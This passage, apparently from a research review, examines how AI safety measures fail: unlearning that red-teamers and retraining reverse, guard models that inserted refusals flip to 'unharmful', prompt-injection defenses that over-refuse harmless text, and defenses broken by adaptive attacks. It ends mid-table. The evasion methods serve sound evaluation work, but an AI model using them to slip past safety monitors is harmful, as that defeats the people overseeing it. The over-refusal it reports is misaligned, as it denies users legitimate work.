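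Format affects how well unlearning generalizes. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) found that methods other than RMU could reach a low loss on the original WMDP texts and still fail to generalize to the benchmark's questions. The paper addressed this by using a language model to turn the texts into questions and answers. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) compared RMU with gradient difference, which trains a model to predict the forget texts badly and the retain texts well. Gradient difference did best when everything was in multiple-choice format, but RMU did better when the forget texts were merely related to the facts in the test. RMU therefore seems to overfit to format less than the other methods do, so its weakness is more likely to be overfitting to topic and vocabulary.

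### The biosecurity test with human red-teamers

In the Scale AI study, Li and colleagues tested whether people could recover unlearned knowledge through an ordinary chat. They sampled 43 of WMDP's biology questions and removed the answer options, so the model had to answer in its own words.

The red-teaming pipeline from the HarmBench experiment did not suit this task because the red-teamers had no technical training in biosecurity and found it difficult to succeed within 30 minutes. Li and colleagues removed the time limit, let them choose which questions to work on, and ended the experiment after a total of 240 hours. People graded all the submissions by hand because HarmBench's grading instructions are not designed for technical biology.

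The human ASR was 39.6 percentage points higher than that of the best single automated attack and 25.6 points higher than that of all six combined, which is a difference of about 17 and 11 questions out of 43. The human ASR was also lower than on any of the four HarmBench defenses, so it must have been between 39.6% and 51.7%. The six automated attacks together therefore can't have succeeded on much more than a quarter of the questions.

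With so few questions, the 25.6-point gap has a margin of error of nearly 20 points either way if we treat the two rates as independent samples. People probably did better than the automated attacks, but their advantage could be modest or very large.

The ASR understates how hard RMU was for the red-teamers to break. Successful attempts took 20.5 minutes on average. If each broken question needed one such attempt, these attempts took up less than eight of the 240 hours, and most of the rest presumably went into failed ones. Li and colleagues suspect that attackers need subject expertise to recover highly technical knowledge. An expert might therefore have broken more questions, and a layperson with half an hour might have broken far fewer.

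The test also used a new version of the defense. Li and colleagues searched over RMU's settings and applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the base model for their other defenses. They checked that WMDP accuracy fell while MMLU accuracy held up, but the original developers might have found settings that resisted human attackers better.

The automated attacks may also have been a weak comparison. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, warn that the noise RMU adds to activations easily disrupts standard versions of GCG. A failed GCG attack can then look like successful unlearning. Some of the human advantage in the Scale AI study may have come from this mismatch rather than from anything special about human conversation.

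### Whether the knowledge is gone

Li, Pan and colleagues offered evidence that RMU does more than hide knowledge. They trained linear probes on the activations of unlearned models to pick the right answers to WMDP questions, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. They also ran GCG on one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. The attack jailbroke the original Yi model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced only gibberish after 2,500.

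Deeb and Roger point out that a probe can find information only in the activations, and a model may store facts in its weights that never show up there. They propose a stricter definition of removal. Suppose that a model has learned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed that fact, nobody could predict from the remaining weights which year the model had originally learned. In the language of information theory, the weights after unlearning, U(θ), and the answer, Y, share no information:

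I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can compute this quantity directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a retraining test. They take a set of independent facts that the model knows and unlearn all of them. They then retrain the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the remaining fifth. Knowing when one event happened doesn't help anyone guess the date of an unrelated one. If accuracy on the untouched facts comes back, those facts must still have been in the weights. The score is

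recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

In tests mainly on Llama 3 8B, the recovery rate for facts the model had learned in its original training was at least 88% after RMU, gradient difference or training on incorrect answers, as long as the model kept its other abilities. The facts included historical dates and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions.

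The 88% recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because it doesn't subtract lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60%, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still have a recovery rate of 42%, because guessing alone would give 25% accuracy. A recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 53%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores leaves about 79% of the original knowledge, which is still too much to support the claim that it was removed.

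The need to preserve other abilities doesn't explain the result either. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain questions fell to 25%, retraining still brought most of the historical dates back. Unlearning worked better on made-up birthdays that they had taught the model shortly beforehand. The recovery rate for these was under 35% for two of the three methods, though still high for RMU. Tests on newly taught facts, which are common in unlearning research, may therefore make a method look more thorough than it is.

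Łucki and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with different tests. They used the public RMU version of Zephyr 7B and trained two other versions. One used negative preference optimization (NPO), which lowers the probability of the answers the model should forget. The other used DPO to make the model refuse questions on the same topics, as an example of ordinary safety training. The table shows accuracy in percent. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP biology and 58.1% on MMLU.

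| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, no attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| WMDP biology, optimized prompts | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| WMDP biology, altered activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| WMDP biology, brief retraining on other material | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| MMLU, no attack | 57.1 | 52.1 | 49.7 |

RMU removed 34.5 points of accuracy. Optimized prompts restored 24 of them without changing the model, and changes to the activations restored all of them. The retraining data didn't contain the missing knowledge, so the model can't have relearned it from that data. RMU was meant to offer something stronger than refusals, but in all three tests it lost more of its apparent gains than the refusal training did.

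Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in NPO, with which models recovered the least hazardous knowledge in every test, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score by six points. They describe RMU as very sensitive to keywords. Once it detects a hazardous concept, it distorts the activations for every later token in the prompt. This is close to the toy classifier's shortcut, with the vocabulary of the forget texts as the marker.

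These recovered scores measure how often the model assigns the highest probability to the correct one of four letters, and a model can pick the right letter without being able to explain the answer. Some of the optimized prompts restored high accuracy while the model still wrote gibberish. Others restored fluent conversation, but the answers were often wrong and overconfident. All of the attacks required access to the model's weights or activations, at least during preparation. Li, Pan and colleagues had proposed RMU for closed models, whose users have no such access.

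The dispute is partly about what unlearning needs to achieve. Deeb and Roger concede that safety does not strictly require removing knowledge, since making it hard enough to reach may be enough in practice. This weaker standard offers little protection for a model with public weights, because anyone can retrain it. A closed model meets the standard only if people cannot easily reach the knowledge by chatting. The Scale AI red-teamers had only a chat window and no expertise, yet they succeeded on at least two fifths of the questions. RMU therefore fell short even of the weaker standard, although each success took the red-teamers some effort.

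More recent work has refined RMU without settling the dispute. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes such methods for disturbing activations without regard to which features carry the unwanted knowledge. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) extends RMU to models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and adds a loss term to suppress hazardous content in that reasoning. Measurement also remains a problem. *K-Bench* (2026) observes that methods that change a model's weights are still evaluated on the assumption that a held-out set of questions and answers is enough to show what the model knows.

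### Filtering the training data

A model can't reveal what it never learned, so developers can instead remove hazardous texts before the original training. For an existing model, this means repeating the whole training run, which is why Deeb and Roger called it impractical. But a developer who is about to train a new model only has to run the filter. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filtering on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, and the filter took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

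The filtered models prevented access to proxies for biological threat knowledge about as well as existing post-training safeguards did, but they were much harder to tamper with. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with post-training safeguards could withstand. This test is harsher than the ones RMU failed, because the retraining texts covered the subject that had been filtered out.

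Filtering still depends on how someone defines the hazardous topic, and a filter can miss relevant texts. The model then learns only what those texts contain, and rewording a question can't elicit what the filter removed. A failure of RMU can expose more, because when it doesn't catch an unfamiliar wording, the model can still draw on everything it knows about the subject.

*Deep Ignorance* found that models trained on filtered data could still use hazardous information included in the prompt, and that circuit-breaking defenses complemented filtering in that case. This limitation of filtering matters more for systems that can search the web or read a user's documents, because they can more easily obtain information the model didn't learn in training.

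Evidence on how data filtering scales with model size is encouraging but limited. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites recent studies in which filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger language models, but the largest had only about 5 billion parameters. Developers of biological models also filter their data. Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, was trained without those of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans. When the paper appeared, it was still unclear how well that protection withstands retraining and whether it improves with model size.

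## Safety classifiers trained on synthetic data

Training a safety classifier takes many labeled examples, which developers often generate with language models. But every model's writing has stylistic patterns, and these patterns can predict the labels.

### A pipeline from start to finish

Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, describe a small classifier that they built at Apple to screen users' prompts. It has 300 million parameters. They made it in four steps:

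1. Experts drew up a list of risks and wrote example prompts for each one, including borderline cases.
2. Language models multiplied the examples by varying their subject, setting and style, and by paraphrasing prompts from public datasets. This produced a million prompts, half of them safe and half unsafe. Censored models, which refuse harmful requests, wrote the safe prompts. Uncensored models wrote the unsafe ones.
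3. Several language models judged each prompt, and the researchers discarded prompts whose labels the judges voted against.
4. The researchers fine-tuned the classifier on the labeled prompts, trying different amounts of generated data and different filters.

In this pipeline, the researchers first label each prompt by what they asked the model to write. If they asked for an unsafe prompt, the output starts out labeled unsafe, whatever it contains. Ilin and colleagues treat these labels as unreliable, so they use judges.

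Judges can catch a mislabeled harmless prompt, but they can't remove a stylistic pattern that many of the unsafe prompts share. Suppose the uncensored model often uses a particular phrase. The judges will approve unsafe prompts containing that phrase because their labels are correct, and the phrase will still predict the labels, like the marker in the toy classifier. Using one kind of model for safe prompts and another for unsafe ones makes this more likely, because any difference in style between the models correlates with the labels. Ilin and colleagues don't report testing whether their classifier had learned to distinguish text from the two kinds of model.

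The results suggest that generated prompts are a poor match for real ones. The table shows the classifier's F1 score on two datasets as generated prompts were added to its training data. One of the datasets, ToxicChat, comes from real conversations between users and a chatbot.

| Generated prompts added | ToxicChat | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| 100,000 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| 200,000 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
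| 500,000 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

Training on the first 100,000 prompts improved the classifier's performance on real conversations, but training on the next 900,000 made it slightly worse. The classifier's score on HarmBench kept rising, but that test contained only unsafe prompts. A classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score, so the increase may only mean that the classifier flagged more prompts.

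The researchers then kept only the generated prompts that a separate model represented as similar to real ToxicChat prompts. Training on this smaller set raised the ToxicChat score from 0.55 to 0.77. This is a large gain, but the filter selected prompts that resembled the test benchmark, so it may not help on prompts from other sources.

The researchers also tried a form of adversarial training, in which reinforcement learning rewarded a generator for prompts that the classifier got wrong. The generator found it easier to earn the reward by writing unsafe prompts when asked for safe ones, and safe prompts when asked for unsafe ones. This made the labels wrong, so the classifier's error was large. After two rounds, the classifier's F1 score on ToxicChat was 0.47, down from 0.69 before it had trained on any of the generator's examples. The value of searching for difficult examples therefore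 depends on how accurately they are labeled.

### How refusals came to predict safety

Many guard models read answers as well as prompts, so developers need examples of harmful and harmless answers to train them. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that the harmless answers often come from safety-trained models and the harmful ones from models without that training. Safety-trained models tend to refuse harmful prompts, so refusal becomes a feature of the harmless class.

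They counted how often this happened in two datasets. One was WildGuardMix, which the Allen Institute for AI built for its guard model, WildGuard-7B. According to *WildGuard* (2024), the training part contains 48,783 prompts without answers and 37,976 with answers. It includes generated jailbreaks, generated plain prompts, real conversations and text by human annotators. The other, GR-Train, is used to train the GuardReasoner family of guards. The table covers only answers to harmful prompts.

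| Type of answer | Label | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal | Harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance | Unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance | Harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Total | | 21,286 | 43,074 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix are labeled "unharmful". A guard that labeled every refusal unharmful and every other answer harmful would be right on 89% of these answers in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train, without considering anything else in the answer.

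The labels are reasonable, since a plain refusal is harmless, but the datasets contain almost no answers that include both a refusal and harmful content. Models sometimes decline a request and then help with it anyway, and a guard trained on these datasets has little chance to learn that the help matters more than the refusal.

### The refusal-cue test

To find out whether guards had learned this shortcut, Feng and colleagues took answers that were known to be harmful and inserted a short refusal, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. They repeated this with three different refusals and measured

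flip rate = harmful answers that at least one refusal flips / all harmful answers in the test

An answer flips if the guard labels it harmful without the refusal and unharmful with the refusal. The researchers also computed the flip rate for three control sentences that contain no refusal, to check whether adding any text would change the guard's labels.

With the refusals at the start of the answer, WildGuard-7B had a flip rate of 37.72%, compared with 0.71% for the control sentences. The flip rate is a percentage of all 282 harmful answers, including those the guard had already missed. WildGuard-7B caught only 67.38% of them before any change, so the refusals flipped more than half of the answers it had caught. Only about 30% of the harmful answers stayed flagged whichever refusal the researchers added.

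One of the three refusals produced the full 37.72% by itself, so repeated tries hardly matter here. Parts of a refusal had smaller effects than the whole, and a fragment that expressed no refusal had no effect, which suggests that the guard isn't reacting to a single keyword.

The refusal's position made some difference on this test set, where the flip rate was about 19% with the refusal in the middle or at the end. On a second test set, from the Aegis2 dataset, the rate was 55% to 59% in all three positions. The shortcut therefore extends beyond the opening words, unlike the refusal training that mostly affects the first few tokens of a chat model's answer.

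The test shows what the guards rely on, not how often they fail in use, so these percentages are not attack success rates. The researchers edited finished answers and did not measure how often a jailbroken model would produce answers like those. They also did not adapt attacks to particular guards.

### Guards trained on differently built data

Aegis2 has a different mix of harmless answers, including 5,200 from Gemma 2 27B, an open model, that do more than refuse. They offer another kind of help, explain the potential harm or steer the conversation somewhere safer. The table compares guards trained on the three datasets when the answer starts with a refusal or a control sentence. All figures are percentages of the 282 harmful answers.

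| Guard | Training data | Caught before any change | Flipped by refusals | Flipped by controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 67.4 | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 74.1 | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 75.5 | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 71.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 64.9 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

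For the two Nemotron guards, adding a refusal had little more effect than adding any other sentence. This is consistent with the training data causing the shortcut but doesn't prove it, because the guards also differ in base model, size and training method. A controlled test would be to train the same guard twice, changing only the harmless answers in the training data.

The added Aegis2 answers give a guard more kinds of safe answer to learn from, but they don't include harmful answers that contain a refusal. Every Aegis2 answer that contains a refusal might still be safe, and Feng and colleagues give no counts to check this. I think a guard probably relies less on refusals when many safe answers lack them, but the study doesn't settle this.

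Flip rates varied considerably among guards whose developers haven't disclosed their training data. The rate was 18.1% for the smallest version of Meta's Llama Guard 3, compared with 4.6% for the controls, and 6.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, compared with 3.9% for the controls. Within each family, the smaller guard was generally more vulnerable.

The researchers also removed much of the shortcut without retraining. They searched each of seven guards for the internal components that produced the flips, then permanently switched those components off. These made up 8.6% of the components in WildGuard-7B and less than 5% in the other guards. WildGuard-7B's flip rate fell from 37.7% to 2.9%, with almost no change in its F1 score on unaltered answers. The guards could still recognize genuine refusals about as well as before, so recognizing a refusal seems to be partly separate from treating it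 as proof of safety.

The repair carried over to other positions in the answer and to another dataset, BeaverTails, where the average flip rate fell from 17% to 4%. But the researchers tested the repaired guards with the same three refusals they had used to find the components, so they did not show that the repair works for other wordings. The repair also leaves any other shortcut in place. GuardReasoner-1B still had a flip rate of 11.7% after the repair.

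### Ten guards on new prompts

Added refusals had little effect on Qwen3Guard-8B, but its accuracy fell the most when Young tested ten guard models on new prompts. It scored 91.0% on prompts from public datasets and 33.8% on 145 new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. The refusal shortcut can't explain this drop, because the models were tested on prompts, not answers. Young considers the pattern consistent with severe overfitting to public benchmarks, possibly because their prompts had leaked into the training data.

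A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that the two sets contain very different shares of harmless prompts, although errors in the source table make the shares hard to work out. The table's harmful prompts add up to the stated 935, but its harmless prompts add up to 610, not the stated 510. The table therefore lists 1,545 prompts, while the paper gives a total of 1,445.

If the stated totals are right, the public set has 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and the new set has 135 harmful and 10 harmless. A guard that lets almost everything through will classify most harmless prompts correctly, so its overall accuracy will be much lower on the new set, even if it is no worse at catching harmful prompts there.

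The table below roughly corrects the published rates by estimating the share of harmful prompts that each guard caught, assuming that it classified the ten new harmless prompts as accurately as harmless prompts in general. It covers the nine guards for which Young reports a drop. Drops are in percentage points and, because of rounding, may not equal the differences between the estimates shown.

| Guard | Reported drop in accuracy | Harmful caught, public (%) | Harmful caught, new (%) | Estimated drop |
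|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 91 | 30 | 61 |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 85 | 38 | 47 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 | 49 | 19 | 30 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 | 49 | 23 | 26 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 83 | 44 | 39 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 33 | 25 | 9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 22 | 19 | 3 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 9.9 | 59 | 50 | 9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 50 | 48 | 2 |

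The drop for Qwen3Guard-8B remains large after the correction. However it classified the ten harmless prompts, its detection rate was at least 53 percentage points lower on the new harmful prompts than on the public ones. The drop for LlamaGuard-3-8B nearly disappears because it missed about four fifths of the harmful prompts in both sets.

Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's performance hardly drops on new attacks, but apparently this is mostly because it performs poorly everywhere. It caught about half of the harmful prompts and misclassified about a third of the harmless ones. In 11.1% of cases it answered the prompt instead of classifying it, which a guard should never do. Young nevertheless suggests that it may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard-8B where developers expect new attacks.

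Most of the public prompts were openly harmful requests or well-known types of jailbreak, whereas more than half of the new ones present a request as business or research. Across all the guards, the error rate on the business prompts was 96.8%. A guard could fail on these prompts because it had memorized public prompts, because it had learned to look for openly harmful wording, or because these prompts are harder.

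Some of the labels are debatable too. The published examples of prompts that a guard should block include a customer's plea for a late refund and a question about which household chemicals are unsafe to mix. Several others are questions about how an organization would detect an attack. Two annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a guard built for another policy could reasonably allow such prompts. Even if the 20 prompts in the two categories that contain the refund and chemicals examples were excluded, Qwen3Guard-8B would have caught at most about 35% of the rest. But if many of the research and business prompts are also harmless, much of its drop could come from a difference in policy.

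Young did not test for leaked prompts. In a separate experiment, Young gave five of the guards the same prompts with seven different sets of instructions, and Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only one point. Young takes this as a sign that the guard had learned general safety concepts. But only the instructions around each prompt changed, so the result can't show how the guard handles unfamiliar requests.

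A better check would test the guard on new prompts of familiar kinds. The guard would fail if it had memorized public prompts but pass if it had learned the style of public jailbreaks. The new set contains ten attempts to override the model's instructions and ten plainly dangerous requests, but the published error rates exclude both groups.

### Trigger words, position and context

A classifier that relies on a shortcut can miss attacks that lack the surface feature and block harmless text that has it. Some of the clearest evidence of both errors comes from defenses against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page, file or other material that a model reads while it works.

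In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested two defenses, StruQ and SecAlign, on versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Both fine-tune the chat model itself instead of training a separate safety classifier. But they learn from similar data, with examples of attacks alongside harmless text, and can pick up the same sort of shortcut.

To measure how often the defenses blocked harmless work, the researchers used 61 pieces of technical documentation that contained words common in attacks. Roughly half dealt with security. The undefended models refused none of the 61. The table shows how many the defended models refused.

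| Defended model | General documentation | Security documentation |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ on Llama 3 | 21 of 30 | 22 of 31 |
| SecAlign on Llama 3 | 1 of 30 | 14 of 31 |
| SecAlign on Mistral | 2 of 30 | 20 of 31 |

With StruQ, Llama 3 seems to have learned to react to the words wherever they appear. With SecAlign, the models reacted mainly when the words appeared in a text about security, so they blocked harmless text less often. But they still seem to have relied on surface features, in this case vocabulary combined with context.

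Li and Zhao also tested for missed attacks, using 289 attacks that avoid typical attack wording, for example by encoding the text or presenting the request indirectly. Llama 3 refused 82.7% of them with no defense, but only 37.4% with StruQ and 26.7% with SecAlign.

The size of that drop means little, because the researchers included 160 of the 289 attacks on the grounds that an undefended model had refused them and a defended model had complied. They describe the collection as a way to find out what kinds of failure occur, not how often. Undefended Mistral refused only 12.8% of the attacks, so it had little protection to lose. The miss rates reported for StruQ on Llama 3 are also inconsistent, since the rates for the three kinds of attack (68%, 78% and 86%) are all higher than the overall rate of 62.6%.

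Li and Zhao found that the same defended models refused harmless text with trigger words and complied with selected attacks that lacked them. They propose that this happens because trigger words, late position and security topics are all correlated with attacks in the training data. But they did not count how often these features appear with attacks, the way the refusal study did for WildGuardMix, and they did not test the effect of position.

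An earlier paper, *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), did test position. The researchers put two unrelated harmless questions in one prompt and recorded how often the model refused each. The table shows the refusal rates (%) for questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

| Model | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defense | 0.5 | 4.0 |
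| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5 | 34.0 |
| Mistral, no defense | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4 | 62.2 |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1 | 89.6 |

The questions were equally harmless in both positions, so the defended models were treating a later position in the prompt as a sign of an attack. They may have learned this because injected instructions usually come after the user's own. Some of this behavior might be useful in an agent that should ignore instructions in whatever it reads, but it is a mistake in an ordinary prompt with two questions.

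Li, Yu and colleagues also tested trigger words more directly, by adding words common in attacks to harmless prompts and comparing the results with those for ordinary technical terms of similar length. The trigger words raised false refusals by up to 50%, while the ordinary terms did not. This comparison is better evidence of a shortcut than the 61 documents, because it changes one feature of a prompt without changing the prompt's purpose.

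Trigger words in outside material can't explain every failure in *The Autonomy Tax*. Li and Zhao also gave the models 97 multi-step tasks, such as finding a file or booking a hotel. On the first step, before reading any outside material, Llama 3 produced a valid action 96.9% of the time without a defense, 52.6% with SecAlign, and 22.7% with StruQ. The researchers still attribute these first-step failures to shortcut learning, but fine-tuning could also have damaged the models' general ability to use tools.

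Many of the first-step failures were recoverable. Llama 3 with StruQ still completed 80.4% of the tasks, compared with 86.6% for undefended Llama 3. But Mistral with SecAlign completed only one of 97 tasks, while undefended Mistral completed 49.

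## Separating overfitting from a stronger attacker

The refusal-cue test could expose a shortcut because the researchers changed only one feature of each answer. Most reported failures of jailbreak defenses involve several changes at once. The new attack is of a different kind from those used in training, and it may also use more turns, make more attempts and adapt to the defense. Those last three advantages could defeat even a defense that had not overfitted.

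### Holding out a family

To isolate overfitting, researchers can change the training data and leave the attacker alone. They train one version of a defense on several attack families, including family f, and another version without f. Then they run the same attacks from f against both versions and against the undefended model. If a higher score means more harmful answers, the results divide the protection against f into two parts:

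transfer = score with no defense − score without f in training

coverage = score without f in training − score with f in training

A defense that has learned to recognize harm should get most of its protection from transfer, while one that has learned the surface features of each attack family will depend on coverage. The attacker is equally strong in all three tests, so a stronger attacker can't explain a large coverage term. The tests also have to use the same requests, number of tries and turns, and judge.

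A low attack success rate on a held-out family isn't enough, because a model that refuses everything will also have one. In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on 30 examples each as a baseline for their own defense. The fine-tuned models rejected 96.1% of attacks on average, including kinds not in the training data, but also rejected about three quarters of ordinary harmless prompts.

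The result also depends on what counts as a separate family. Obidov and colleagues describe six of their nine attack types as unseen. Five of those six are gradient searches like GCG, which was in the training data, and only PAIR works in a different way.

### AlphaSteer on Mistral-7B

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, ran a held-out-family test on AlphaSteer, a defense that corrects a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights alone. In simplified form, it replaces the activations h with

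h + λΦh

The matrix Φ is learned from examples, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Training makes Φh push jailbreaks toward refusal and stay close to zero for harmless prompts.

Chen and colleagues trained four versions for Mistral-7B, each on a different set of attack families, and tested them on HarmBench. The table shows their StrongREJECT scores, where lower is safer. A small fine-tuned model grades how harmful and precise each answer is. Partly harmful answers also raise the score, so a score of 30 doesn't mean that 30% of the attacks succeeded.

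| Families in training | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzzer | PAIR | TAP | FewShot | Average of families not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 63.34 | 74.67 | 51.34 | 62.86 | 65.49 | 40.59 | 59.72 |
| GCG | 8.78 | 35.78 | 27.13 | 38.47 | 41.26 | 18.80 | 32.29 |
| GCG, AutoDAN | 8.12 | 1.89 | 24.39 | 37.45 | 38.38 | 16.67 | 29.23 |
| GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer | 8.43 | 1.52 | 4.21 | 35.66 | 36.72 | 16.38 | 29.58 |
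| All six | 8.22 | 1.84 | 3.40 | 7.77 | 7.20 | 6.75 | – |

When trained on GCG alone, AlphaSteer scores 8.78 on GCG and averages 32.29 on the other five attack families. Adding a family to the training data sharply lowers the score on that family, from 35.78 to 1.89 for AutoDAN and from 24.39 to 4.21 for GPTFuzzer. The average on the families still left out barely improves, staying near 29.

The averages in the last column cover different families, so they are not quite comparable. PAIR, TAP and FewShot are missing from the training data in all three partial versions. Their average falls from 32.8 to 30.8 to 29.6 as other families are added, then to 7.2 once the training data includes them. Adding two other families therefore improved protection against these attacks by about three points, and training on the attacks directly improved it by another 22.

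The undefended scores show that AlphaSteer did generalize to some extent. Across the five families other than GCG, the average score is 59.0 with no defense, 32.3 after training on GCG alone, and 5.4 after training on all six families. About half of the protection therefore carried over to unseen families (transfer, about 27 points), and the rest appeared only after AlphaSteer trained on those families (coverage, also about 27 points).

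The pattern in this table is closest to the toy classifier's shortcut. Stronger attackers don't seem to explain it. Chen and colleagues report adaptive attacks separately, so the attacks here appear to be static, and each column presumably uses the same ones throughout. Simple memorizing is also unlikely if none of the training requests appear in HarmBench, as was the case in the paper's main experiments.

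Chen and colleagues think that AlphaSteer learns corrections around the jailbreaks it was trained on and leaves the correction undefined in other regions of activation space. Their explanation is consistent with the method, which trains Φ to push some activations and leave others alone. An unfamiliar jailbreak may produce activations that this training didn't cover.

The experiment tested one defense on one model and added attack families in only one order. The published scores have no error bars. No version was trained only on plain harmful requests, so training on GCG in particular may account for little of the 27 points of transfer. Over-refusal figures exist only for the full version, which wrongly refused 25.6% of borderline harmless prompts from OR-Bench, compared with 1.7% for the undefended model.

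Circuit breakers, which need no jailbreaks in training, averaged 5.42 across the same six families on the same model. By this measure they generalized as well as a defense trained on every family. But they also refused 83.3% of the borderline prompts, so much of that apparent generalization may come from refusing anything that looks suspicious.

### Other held-out tests

Detectors can fail in the same way. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Fomin measured AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. On new prompts from the same datasets, the AUC was 0.996 to 0.997. When Fomin held each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the pooled AUC was 0.912, so the share of wrongly ranked pairs rose from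 about 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models from three families, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Fomin also looked for the features responsible. Each feature has a weight in the detector, and its retention is

retention = smallest value, over all held-out datasets, of (weight without the dataset / weight with all datasets)

A feature that signals malice in general should have a retention near 1. If its weight drops sharply or changes sign when a single dataset is left out, the detector was probably using it to recognize that dataset. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts. The datasets were also easy to tell apart, since a separate classifier identified the source of a prompt with 96.6% accuracy.

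This is strong evidence of overfitting in the broad sense, because nobody revised the prompts in response to the probes. Fomin makes the same distinction, describing the held-out test as a measure of static change in the data and adaptive attacks as a complementary check. However, the datasets cover several tasks, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and plain harmful requests, so leaving out a dataset can remove a task from training as well as a style.

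Some held-out tests find no gap. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) held out each of four families of attacks that try to extract a model's hidden instructions. Its detector caught 99.98% of the held-out attacks on average, with no false alarms. All four families have the same goal, which may make them easier to recognize than jailbreaks. The harmless prompts in training and testing also came from the same pool, so the detector could have learned to recognize that pool and flag everything else.

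AttentionSwitch is a more relevant counterexample. It rescales the output of about a fifth of a model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different tokens. Obidov and colleagues trained one version on only 15 plain harmful requests and 15 harmless prompts, with no jailbreaks, then ran GCG and PAIR directly against the defended models. Across five models, the defense raised the average rejection rate from 59.2% to 85.2%. Against PAIR, the benefit was 45 percentage points on Vicuna-13B but only 7 on Llama 3.1 8B.

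Narrow training data therefore doesn't always produce a narrow defense. AlphaSteer and AttentionSwitch both act on a model's internals, yet AttentionSwitch resisted two attack families that were absent from its training data, even when the attacks were adapted to it. The two experiments use different models and measures, so we can't tell from them which part of the design made the difference.

### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

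Nasr and colleagues (October 2025) kept the defenses fixed and made the attacker much stronger. For each of 12 defenses, they chose the approach they thought most likely to work: gradient search, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search guided by a language model, or human red-teaming. The attackers had large budgets, and the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

Only two of the 12, circuit breakers and RPO, are jailbreak defenses. The reinforcement-learning attack broke circuit breakers on 100% of HarmBench requests, while people in the Scale AI study had broken them on only about half the requests. An automated attack can therefore defeat this defense without human creativity, once it adapts. RPO places an optimized protective text in the prompt. Reinforcement learning succeeded against it 98% of the time and gradient search 96%.

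The other ten defenses target prompt injection. StruQ failed in every case tested. MetaSecAlign, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on static attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. The attack on Data Sentinel made the model perform the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as on an undefended model.

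The table gives results for seven more defenses on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks and reads text that an attacker has planted. The fourth column is the median number of queries the search needed for its first success, excluding cases where it never succeeded.

| Defense | Static ASR (%) | Adaptive ASR (%) | Median queries | Tasks completed (%) |
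|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 13 | 74.2 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 14 | 75.3 |
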